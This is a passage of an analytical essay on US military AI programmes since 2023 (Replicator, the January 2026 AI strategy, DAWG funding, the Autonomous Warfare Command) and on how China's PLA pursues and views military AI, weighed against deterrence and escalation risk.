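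Schmidt and Work argue mainly against "wholesale retreat", so their case against restraint applies less to someone like McCallion, who wants fewer commitments abroad. They also don't keep entirely to the more modest goal. The report calls overmatch "unattainable" but then offers a plan to "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch". An American force that could defeat China generally would threaten Beijing much more than one that could only stop an invasion of Taiwan, and would give it a stronger reason to build up its own forces.

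The most contentious proposal in the report is "dynamic deterrence". The United States now answers Chinese pressure with brief visits by a few expensive ships and aircraft. Lyons and colleagues would replace these with large numbers of autonomous vehicles that stay in the region and operate close to Chinese forces. The United States would also carry out more aggressive cyber and information operations. Constant contact would reassure allies and teach American units how their opponents behave. Lyons and colleagues admit that this would increase the risk of "unintended actions or miscalculations". They say the benefits justify that risk, but they don't estimate the size of either the benefits or the risk.

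### What the authors concede

NSCAI wanted an AI-ready military, but it also described how AI could start or widen a war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warns that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favour designs that react quickly, which leaves people less time to oversee them. A weapon might malfunction, opposing systems might interact in ways nobody had tested, or a person or machine might misread a signal. Faster fighting also leaves less time to de-escalate.

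They still opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on a definition, inspectors would need to see the code inside each weapon, and the commissioners expected Russia and China to make promises they would not keep. They made five recommendations instead:

- Declare publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same.
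- Discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in existing talks, and start similar talks with China. These might lead to rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, or to software "tripwires" that prevent escalation without human intervention.
- Work with allies on standards for designing, testing and using AI weapons.
- Look for ways to verify future agreements without exposing military secrets. A weapon might keep records of what it did, for example, which inspectors could spot-check.
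- Fund research on keeping these weapons from spreading, such as locks against unauthorised users. The United States shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commissioners were not sure that AI had an equivalent that would make a rival's weapons safer without also making them much better.

The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify a pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but thought it would still help because each government would have less reason to fear that the others were automating. Yet they rejected a ban on autonomous weapons partly because it could not be verified. They probably treated the two differently because the nuclear pledge only repeated existing American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons that the Pentagon wanted.

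In a 2022 essay, Schmidt went further than the commission. He argued that an opponent may not understand an AI system's logic or be able to influence it with ordinary signals and feints, and that even the system's owner may not know how powerful it is. If weapons can change in ways their creators did not expect, he wrote, calculations of deterrence could "turn illusory". He called for reciprocal limits and suggested that the powers begin by agreeing on what basic terms mean and learning one another's red lines.

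Sensors now make it very hard to hide an aircraft carrier or a column of tanks. In their 2025 letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari also warn that this transparency, although it favours the defence, "paradoxically raises the risk of preemption". They do not explain the paradox. Transparency probably favours the defence because an attacker has to move, and anything that moves in the open can be seen and hit. It probably raises the risk of preemption because runways and carriers are just as visible, and the safest time to destroy them is before they launch anything. The same letter says AI will provide "the critical early warnings we need to act first". Acting first could mean moving ships out of range, but it could also mean striking, and Chinese planners would have to allow for that.

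In a 2026 interview with Gardels, *AI & Drones*, Schmidt warned of what he called the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side requires a person to approve each shot and the other does not, the cautious side risks losing, and its soldiers may die. Schmidt doubted that democracies could keep requiring that approval for long. He compared the situation to poison gas in the First World War, which everyone had agreed beforehand not to use. Once one side used it, the other could not resist the pressure to do the same.

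He expects operators to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each attack, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. Jamming adds to the pressure for this change, because a drone that loses its radio link must either abort its attack or complete it autonomously. But jamming also removes this weaker form of control, because a supervisor cannot stop a drone without a link to it.

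The history of poison gas is partly encouraging, because it shows that restraint can last when it is mutual. Britain and Germany both had gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other, partly for fear of retaliation. Mutual restraint is harder to maintain with autonomous weapons, because soldiers know when they have been gassed, but the victim of a drone strike may have no way of telling whether a person approved it.

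### Whether the warnings fit the argument

The commission's warnings can be reconciled with the case for superiority. Schmidt and Work mainly want to prevent a deliberate attack, while the warnings are mostly about unplanned escalation. The same weapons could make a deliberate attack less likely and unplanned escalation more likely. The commission recommended building the weapons, testing them carefully and talking to rivals about them. That position is coherent, but it depends on the testing and talks taking place. If Schmidt is right about the asymmetry of restraint, careful testing and human approval are among the first things a government under pressure will give up.

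His point about unpredictable weapons is harder to reconcile with this argument, because an advantage that even its owner cannot measure is unlikely to deter a rival. Schmidt offered a different theory at a conference in May 2025, recorded in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025). If two opponents each had a million drones and relied on AI to plan attack and defence, he suggested, the outcome would be so unpredictable that both would be too frightened to fight. He acknowledged that this view "may be naive", and mentioned a senior Pentagon official who worried that so much weaponry overhead would weaken deterrence.

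Both men could be right, but at different times. Fear of the unknown may keep a government from starting a war when things are calm. Once a crisis begins, the same uncertainty makes the other side's moves harder to interpret, and a million drones ready to launch give each side a strong reason to strike first. Schmidt's theory also depends little on superiority, since the two sides in his example are equal.

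Transparency helps deter an invasion of Taiwan because Taiwan's troops can dig in and hide, while a Chinese fleet has to cross the strait in the open. But it also exposes American ships and aircraft coming to Taiwan's aid, which would have to cross far more open water within view of Chinese sensors. If the defence really has the advantage, the most useful weapons are those already in place when the war starts.

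Schmidt seems to agree. At the same conference he dismissed defending Taiwan with aircraft carriers and proposed building small drone boats that can travel just below the surface. Stationed in advance, they could sink landing ships and help prevent a blockade. This is a simple form of deterrence by denial. It would not threaten the Chinese mainland or require the United States to lead China in AI generally. But it would need plenty of replacement boats, and a shortage of replacements was the problem in the imagined war of 2027.

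The letter also concedes, as Work had, that many innovations no longer bring lasting advantages. An American lead might then shrink and grow from year to year, and whenever a government saw its position as briefly favourable, it would have a motive for preventive war. SCSP proposes that the United States stay ahead by adapting faster than China. Even if that works, Beijing could come to expect that it will fall further behind, a danger that Work's plan had already raised.

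### Schmidt's business interests

Schmidt stands to make money from the kind of war he describes. According to Gardels, he has been heavily involved in developing AI-powered drones for Ukraine through ventures such as White Stork and Swift Beat, and is chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space. DroneXL (2024) reported him saying that the war turned him into a "licensed arms dealer". Blum (2026) reports that his newest company, Bolt Data & Energy, develops power and data centre sites in West Texas. Roll Call reported that a fund set up by Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, pays for SCSP.

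When the Atlantic essay came out, *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022) criticized the magazine for not telling readers that Schmidt and Work both had financial stakes in great-power competition. The criticism is fair, because readers need that information to judge advice about spending. Responsible Statecraft has its own position, since its publisher, the Quincy Institute, campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy.

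These interests matter most for the spending recommendations. Lyons and colleagues want the Department of War to put at least 1% of its budget into a new innovation fund, which would be close to $10 billion a year out of nearly $1 trillion. They also want each armed service to spend at least 20% of its procurement budget on fast-improving technologies. Companies that make drones and military software would benefit, and Schmidt's could be among them, although the drone work that Gardels mentions is for Ukraine.

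Schmidt's business interests do not make the argument wrong, and other people can check its claims about China's missiles. Schmidt has also drawn lessons from Ukraine that do not favor his business. He told the Milken audience that he had once thought it would be enough to build drones that use AI to find and hit their targets. He learned that radio links also matter a great deal, because targets move and operators want to see what they are hitting.

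Schmidt's business interests are a better reason for caution when he predicts what governments will do. He expects that democracies will not keep requiring a person to approve every shot. He presents this as a danger, but the prediction suits him as a seller of autonomous drones.

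## American military AI programmes since 2023

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced a programme called Replicator. She wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people with autonomous systems cheap enough to lose, much as SCSP had proposed in Offset-X the year before. She promised several thousand within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

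Technical and procurement problems delayed Replicator's deliveries, and in 2025 the Pentagon dissolved the programme and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). There appears to be no official public count of what arrived, so it is hard to tell how far short the programme fell. A Senate staff member told reporters that Replicator bought equipment but lacked a coherent way to prepare it for use and get it to commanders. Work had warned that organisation would matter more than devices. Drones without trained crews or a plan for using them give Chinese planners little reason to think an invasion would fail.

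### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy in a six-page memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted it as the third such strategy in four years. The strategy's goal is an "AI-first" fighting force that redesigns its plans and procedures as if AI had been available when it first wrote them.

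Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how fast to move. Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly, and had to give a first demonstration to users within six months.

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and hitting it.
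- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to change how the United States deters its rivals.
- GenAI.mil offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy AI agents for routine work.

The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites an official who said that more than 1.3 million people in the department had tried GenAI.mil. With its help, an Army corps wrote a set of operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. The official did not address whether the orders were as good as usual. If they were, the tool saved a lot of staff work, but this is not evidence of how far the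 combat projects have progressed.

Much of the memo is about removing obstacles. Officials normally test a system, certify it and authorise it to run on secure networks before the military fields it. The memo lists all of these steps among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release. AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot add their own restrictions. Commanders who leave AI and autonomy out of their exercises face a funding review.

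The board may be able to waive parts of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive is department policy, not a statute, and the memo's wording seems to allow such waivers, though it does not mention the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a mandatory review process for autonomous weapons and AI to its draft defence policy bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The board could not waive that process if it became law.

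### Project Grant and "dynamic pressure"

The memo describes Project Grant in one sentence, as a project to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The department's press release repeated the sentence without adding any detail.

"Static postures" presumably means forces kept in known places as a standing warning, such as those at the air base on Okinawa. "Speculation" fairly describes how governments judge whether such a warning works, because when no attack comes, there is no record of why. The rest could mean at least two things.

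Grant could be a forecasting tool. The memo lists it under intelligence, not warfighting, which suggests software that tracks how a rival reacts to American exercises, deployments or sanctions and estimates which ones change its behaviour. The results would be "interpretable" if an analyst could see why the software reached its estimate. Such a tool might have helped Washington in Korea in 1950. It might also show that some displays of force only annoy Beijing, and that Washington could stop them.

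On the other reading, the United States would run a continuing campaign of moves, watching each response and using AI to choose the next move. This would resemble the "dynamic deterrence" that Lyons and colleagues proposed a few months earlier. The memo does not explain the name, but it would fit this reading if it refers to Ulysses S. Grant, who wore down the Confederate army in 1864 by attacking it almost without pause.

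Unlike a standing threat, constant pressure hurts a rival even when it behaves well. In the earlier example, a government that puts its chance of victory at 0.45 expects to lose 9 by attacking, so it keeps the status quo, which is worth 0. If steady pressure lowers the value of the status quo to −15, attacking becomes the better choice. The pressure deters only if it also makes an attack look less promising. If it cut the estimated chance of victory to 0.4, attacking would be worth −18 and the government would still wait.

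The results would also be hard to interpret. Suppose American drones patrol near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese flights fall by a third the following week. Beijing might be backing down, or it might have finished an exercise or be resting its crews before an attack. The software would learn mostly from peacetime reactions, which may be a poor guide to a crisis. Chinese commanders who suspected an experiment could also stage their reactions to mislead the software.

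The public documents do not identify the rival, the kinds of pressure, the data, or the official who would approve each move. The memo refers to a classified annex, which may contain more details. The first demonstration was due by 9 July 2026, but there seems to be no public account of one. So far, Grant is evidence of what the department wants to do, and nobody outside the department can say whether it has changed any rival's behaviour.

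### The money

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for about $54.6 billion for DAWG, roughly 240 times as much as the year before. Including all other budget lines for drones and defences against them, the request came to about $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). This would have been the largest investment in such technology in American history, as Pentagon officials said, but Congress did not agree to it.

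Most of the request depended on a reconciliation bill that did not exist. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that more than $53 billion of DAWG's money relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, separately from the annual spending bills. By June, Senate appropriators were already playing down the chances of another such bill for defence (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*).

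In November the appropriators produced a draft of their own, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, previous year | $225.9 million | Received |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested, mostly through reconciliation |
| Additional regular funding for DAWG | $3 billion | Senate committee draft |
| All drone and counter-drone work, including DAWG's $3 billion | $6.2 billion | Senate committee draft |
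| Additional munitions purchases and production | $47.2 billion | Senate committee draft |

The $3 billion is about 5% of the request, though it would still be more than ten times DAWG's previous budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for drones with one-time money, though not to the drones themselves, because companies will not build factories for a single payment. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee had the same complaint about Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, arguing that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success.

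AI software has a separate funding problem. Commanders mostly buy planning and decision tools from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, so a commander who has to choose between flight hours and a software licence will often choose the flight hours. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 drained those accounts. Lackey (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June included nothing specifically for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software and would gain from a dedicated budget line, as he acknowledges.

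### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to equip and train forces. Hegseth said Ukraine showed that no single type of drone wins a war, and that the military needs a system built to adapt. He wants fighting units to work directly with engineers and companies, and ordered new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

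That is a sensible response to what went wrong with Replicator. Senate staff had made a similar diagnosis in June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill proposed a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee's summary describes the bill as permitting such a command, not requiring one. The draft would also give the command special powers over testing, so the organisation in a hurry to use a weapon might have a large say in whether it is ready.

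By early December the command had an approved mission but no commander. In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, officials promised to send the president a nominee by 7 January 2027 and to discuss the necessary legal powers with Congress before the new year. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. He could probably set up much of the organisation that way, but a new combatant command needs legislation.

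Part of Agincourt's job is to bring scattered efforts together, but so far their number is growing. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command in April (U.S. Southern Command, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army created another autonomy command two days after Hegseth's speech, according to Demarest (*Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026).

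In the same speech Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will advise on the future of warfare. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) argues that these plans invite conflicts of interest and lack oversight. Musk and Luckey have a clear conflict of interest, since they would advise the department on which technologies it needs while selling it some of them. Anduril makes autonomous weapons, and Musk's AI model, Grok, is available on GenAI.mil.

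### How much of this is about deterring China

Hicks openly presented Replicator as an answer to China. The January memo does not name China and mentions deterrence only in the sentence on Project Grant. It treats AI as a race that the United States must keep winning, and leaves readers to assume that winning will prevent a war. The approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command includes delivering "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which means making an opponent spend more to destroy American machines than the United States spends to replace them. Although the mission statement does not link this to deterrence, it could support deterrence by denial, because China could not count on exhausting American forces quickly.

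The National Defense Strategy, published later in January 2026, is more explicit about China than the document on AI, which barely discusses deterrence. It ranks deterring China second, after defending the United States itself, and relies on denial, with forces along the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. AI has little role in this plan and appears mainly as one of several new technologies to adopt while rebuilding the arms industry.

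*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes rivals' plans for AI-driven warfare as pressing American forces to adopt AI faster, partly to preserve their ability to deter. It also warns that AI will increasingly shape how commanders interpret events before they make decisions. That influence is a reason to test AI carefully, but the pressure to adopt it faster makes careful testing less likely.

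### Testing at speed

The January memo directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what people intend, but the phrase could also refer to disagreement between Pentagon offices, and the memo does not define it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* represents the critics' view.

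Under Hegseth's approach, units would test new systems in the field, report within days and get frequent updates. Replicator's troubles show the harm slow procurement can do, and quick field trials are a good way to find common faults, but they are poor at finding rare ones. If a targeting system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 200 uses has about an 82% chance of showing no error at all. A new model every few weeks makes this worse, because a clean record with the old model may not carry over to its replacement.

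The memo's emphasis on speed makes sense for GenAI.mil, but the memo applies the same rule to the kill chain. An error in a draft order is tolerable because an officer can correct it, but an error in a drone near Chinese forces could start an accidental escalation.

### Missiles before software

American forces used up many munitions in 2026, and Senate appropriators wrote that the year's operations had exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's September report to Congress on its defence strategy played down the shortage. In August, Defense One published experts' blunter judgement that the country had too few interceptors to deter a war with China.

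The earlier example with 100 launchers a side shows why the supply of interceptors matters. When the United States had the better defences, it kept 80 launchers after a Chinese first salvo, and its reply left China with 52. If the United States has interceptors for only half of the incoming missiles, it stops 40 instead of 80 and keeps 40 launchers, and its weaker reply leaves China with 76. Those are the same results as when American defences stopped only 40% of missiles, even though the software is as good as before.

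AI can make a small stock of interceptors last longer by choosing which incoming missiles to ignore, as Iron Dome does, and cheap drones can take over some of the work of expensive missiles. These savings are limited, and the drones must be built first. For a war in the next year or two, the critics are probably right that full munitions stocks would deter China more than better software. The Senate committee's draft reflects similar priorities, giving munitions nearly 16 times as much new money as DAWG.

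Washington has said publicly that its stocks are low now and that a powerful autonomous force will arrive in late 2027. If China's leaders believed both statements and already expected a war, they would have a motive for a preventive attack before the new force arrived. If they noticed how little of the money Congress had approved, they might feel less urgency, but the planned force would also deter them less.

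## How China and Russia see military AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI for much the same reason Robert Work did. It would rather change the contest than try to catch up with a rival where that rival is strongest. Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages, which Stokes (2024) explained in testimony to a US congressional commission. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization connects them through networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization adds AI, big data, quantum computing and other new technologies. The PLA expects this to lead to intelligentized warfare, in which AI drives information processing, decisions and unmanned forces.

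The stages of modernization overlap. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that in a 2017 speech Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, called this a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a slower car can pass at a bend in a race. If AI changes how wars are fought, a long American lead in submarines or aircraft carriers may matter less.

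The next deadline is 2027. Party leaders set it privately in late 2019 and announced it in October 2020. The public version only asks the PLA to "accelerate the integrated development" of all three stages, but American officials read far more into it. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says the PLA links 2027 to three abilities: winning a war over Taiwan, restraining the United States with nuclear and other strategic weapons, and deterring other countries in the region. The report's summary concludes that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which does not mean that it plans to start one by then. The full chapter is more cautious than the summary. It uses "likely" when explaining each ability and notes that China has not revealed the main requirements.

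China has published no official concept for intelligentized warfare. In a report mostly covering 2024, the Pentagon found that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine and experimenting as it went. Outsiders have to infer the idea from speeches, journal articles and purchases, and can easily mistake one officer's prediction for a plan.

### Breaking the battle network

The PLA has a clearer idea of how to beat a stronger opponent. In system destruction warfare, it would try to paralyse enemy forces by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that connect them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) notes that the Pentagon considers this the likely "principal theory guiding" the PLA's way of war. Work had described much the same plan.

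An example with invented numbers shows why jamming is attractive. Suppose an American missile hits a Chinese ship only if a satellite finds the ship, a data link passes on its position, a headquarters orders the strike, and the missile gets through. If each step works 90% of the time, about 66 of every 100 missiles hit. Destroying a third of the missiles before launch cuts that to 44. Jamming the data link instead, so that it works only 30% of the time, cuts it to 22. The American remedy is to have spare links. With three independent links that each work 30% of the time, at least one works about 66% of the time, and about 48 missiles hit.

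AI would help the PLA decide which parts of the American military system are most worth attacking. Since 2021, PLA writers have discussed a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. As the Pentagon describes it, a network of Chinese sensors and command systems would use AI and big data to find American weak points. The PLA would then attack them with whatever suited the target, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyberattack.

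This way of fighting works best when it starts early, before the enemy has spread out its forces or switched to backup links. PLA-affiliated texts recommend using cyber operations and similar means early in a conflict to win control of information. China officially calls its strategy "active defence" and promises to strike only after it has been attacked. The Pentagon reads active defence as allowing pre-emptive operations once a conflict is under way or close. Both can be true if Beijing decides for itself what counts as an attack, so its promise offers an American commander little reassurance in a crisis.

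### An army without recent battles

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and no serving Chinese commander has fought with the PLA's present weapons and organisation. PLA commentators call the complacency that comes from a long peace "peace disease", a term Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) took as the title of *Peace Disease*. The Pentagon reports that senior Chinese leaders are well aware of the problem.

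Many armed forces are buying software that compares options and recommends one, which may seem a good substitute for experience. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special reason to buy such systems, because it doubts its own officers' judgement. The PLA also relies heavily on computer wargames, which it hopes will make its plans more "scientific". Staff officers are supposed to show a commander the likely result of each course of action, and specialised "blue forces" copy American equipment and tactics so that Chinese units can practise against them. The Pentagon is almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to its wargames.

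A program trained on Chinese military exercises learns about an American force as Chinese officers imagine it. If that force gives up too early in the exercises, or its headquarters collapses too easily, the program will recommend plans that work only against that imagined opponent. This could weaken deterrence, because a precise figure from a simulation might give Chinese leaders confidence that their officers' experience doesn't justify.

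AI could also make China and Russia more cautious if realistic simulations repeatedly showed an invasion failing. This would depend largely on whether staff officers felt free to report those results.

### What the PLA is buying

The PLA advertises for some of its AI in public. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that it published in 2023 and 2024, and concentrated on those for command, intelligence and targeting. These included:

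- tools that would gather news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension;
- a system to control more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- software to recognise submarines in sonar data and improve the homing of torpedoes;
- algorithms to work out satellites' orbits and notice when they change;
- a "deepfake" system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages.

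The requests show what the PLA most wants to overcome. Many concern American submarines, which are hard for China to detect and could sink an invasion fleet. Others concern satellites, which American forces rely on to find targets and communicate. Most of the targeting requests deal with finding, identifying and tracking targets, and few deal with judging the damage afterwards. If these tools worked, they would address a weakness that Jones and colleagues identify, which is that the PLA could struggle to find and hit targets it has not planned for.

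Nobody outside China knows how many of the requested systems work. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. The sample includes no requests for major weapons and leaves out anything classified, so it probably overstates the share of small commercial projects. In the space requests, the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object to observe. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the findings.

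Contracts are better evidence than requests because they show that a supplier has agreed to deliver something. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 338 companies and institutions involved in the PLA's AI purchases. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than any other group. China's large state arms companies have struggled with this technology, so the PLA is turning to commercial suppliers, as the Pentagon has. Its requests have named DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech company iFlyTek, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

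The PLA also wants the large language models that civilians use. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found procurement records for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA wanted them for cyber exercises in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and sought servers to run such models for a command system. Other uses it explored included writing software and handling medical records. The PLA has also sought chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train AI for defence.

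It is harder to find out what is in service. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 parade in Beijing where the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The parade was evidence that the PLA had built these systems, but not of how well their software copes with jamming. The evidence on sensors and missiles is firmer. The Pentagon reports that by the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites that could collect intelligence, and could probably carry out effective strikes 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from its coast. Unmanned systems were also appearing more often in exercises. The PLA therefore has much of the network to which it wants to add AI, but the claim that AI already runs that network in any important way is still mostly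 an inference from doctrine.

### The weaknesses Chinese authors describe

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. Twenty of these came from authors affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. They complained that the PLA had trouble collecting, managing and analysing data, that it lacked advanced sensors, and that its technical standards and testing were inadequate. They also worried about keeping networks secure and communications working in a hard fight. The PLA would need both for system destruction warfare, and the United States would be attacking them.

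Many of the Chinese writers did not think AI was trustworthy enough for war. They feared that unreliable systems could start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops. Their concerns undercut the common American view that China's military is rushing ahead without such doubts.

Criticising the PLA openly can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. An author who calls for better sensors presumably thinks the current ones are inadequate. This inference is reasonable but may exaggerate the problem, since American authors call for better sensors too. The articles also predate the spread of large language models, a field in which the Pentagon says Chinese developers narrowed the American lead during 2024. A better language model would help an officer write reports or programs, but it could not supply sonar recordings that the navy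 never made.

The sharpest critics of party control over command are American. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which party leaders regard as a strength because it keeps the army loyal. Jones and colleagues expect the arrangement to cause disagreement and delay in battle. They also note that recent purges have removed many operational commanders and reached into the Central Military Commission. They deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance other reports that focus on Chinese strengths, and relied partly on people who have met the PLA only in peacetime.

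AI could make this system of command better or worse. A headquarters with a full picture of the battle could direct distant units more closely, which would suit the party. But software that finds a target in seconds is of little use if two officers then have to agree on what to do. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick thinks centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from getting the full benefit of such tools. Units used to waiting for instructions would also suffer most when jamming cut them off.

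Corruption may harm Chinese military AI more than political commissars do. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false proficiency reports among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA. An AI system trained on such records would rate units as ready when they were not.

### Beijing's warnings and its conduct

China has publicly warned about military AI for years. In December 2021, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* called on countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to prevent strategic miscalculation, loss of trust, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. It said weapons should stay under human control and people should be able to suspend them at any time, a standard that a human on the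 loop would meet.

In a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, the People's Republic of China (2022) called weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, run without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little.

Beijing made the accusation behind these appeals more openly in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper says that "a certain country", clearly the United States, "seeks absolute strategic superiority", while China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It immediately adds that China "advances its military intelligence", apparently the translators' phrase for intelligentization, in line with global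 trends and its own security needs.

China's purchases do not violate its 2021 position paper, which left countries free to develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence. China's denial of an arms race is much harder to accept, because the PLA measures itself against a "strong enemy", has set dates for catching up, and is buying tools to find that enemy's submarines. China and the United States are both in an arms race in any ordinary sense of the term.

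The worry about miscalculation may still be sincere. The papers Bresnick read were written in Chinese for other specialists, so their writers had little reason to perform for foreigners. But PLA texts on "war control" teach that good planning can govern the pace and scale of a war, and the Pentagon sees the PLA growing more comfortable with conventional escalation. Late in 2024 the PLA also ignored the top American general's request for a call, which is hard to square with a fear of misunderstandings. Perhaps commanders believe that they can control escalation, while engineers are less sure about the technology.

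If Beijing comes to rely on tools that predict political events, American signals will pass through software before they reach a Chinese leader. Suppose Washington moves a carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis. A program trained on exercises might classify the move as dispersal before an attack. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States may need new ways to signal its intentions, and they recommend talks on the responsible use of these systems. People also miss signals without software, as Washington did with Beijing's warnings in 1950. A tool that tracked many sources might do better than people, if its users knew how often it was wrong.

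### How American programmes look from Beijing

In the preface to its 2025 report, the Pentagon denies any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and then promises to be "so strong that aggression is not even considered". An American reader sees that promise as deterrence, but a Chinese reader who regards Taiwan as part of China may see it as a plan to keep the country divided by force, and may put little weight on the denial.

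Other American documents would deepen the suspicion. SCSP's staff want to undermine China's command systems and its censorship, and the January 2026 AI strategy treats many safety checks as "blockers". Jones and colleagues recommend that in wartime the United States attack PLA networks to "sow discord" between commanders and commissars. Chinese planners would recognise this as their own concept of system destruction warfare. These are mostly proposals from research organisations rather than government policy, but foreign governments do not always make that distinction. Americans, too, often infer Chinese policy from the writings of individual PLA officers.

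Some of this account infers Chinese thinking from texts that Beijing can read. The 2025 white paper names no American AI programme, and its complaints about alliances and intermediate-range missiles in Asia are more specific than anything in it about software. But the Pentagon reports that PLA researchers want Chinese strategy to respond to recent American defence strategies and show significant anxiety about American efforts to compete.

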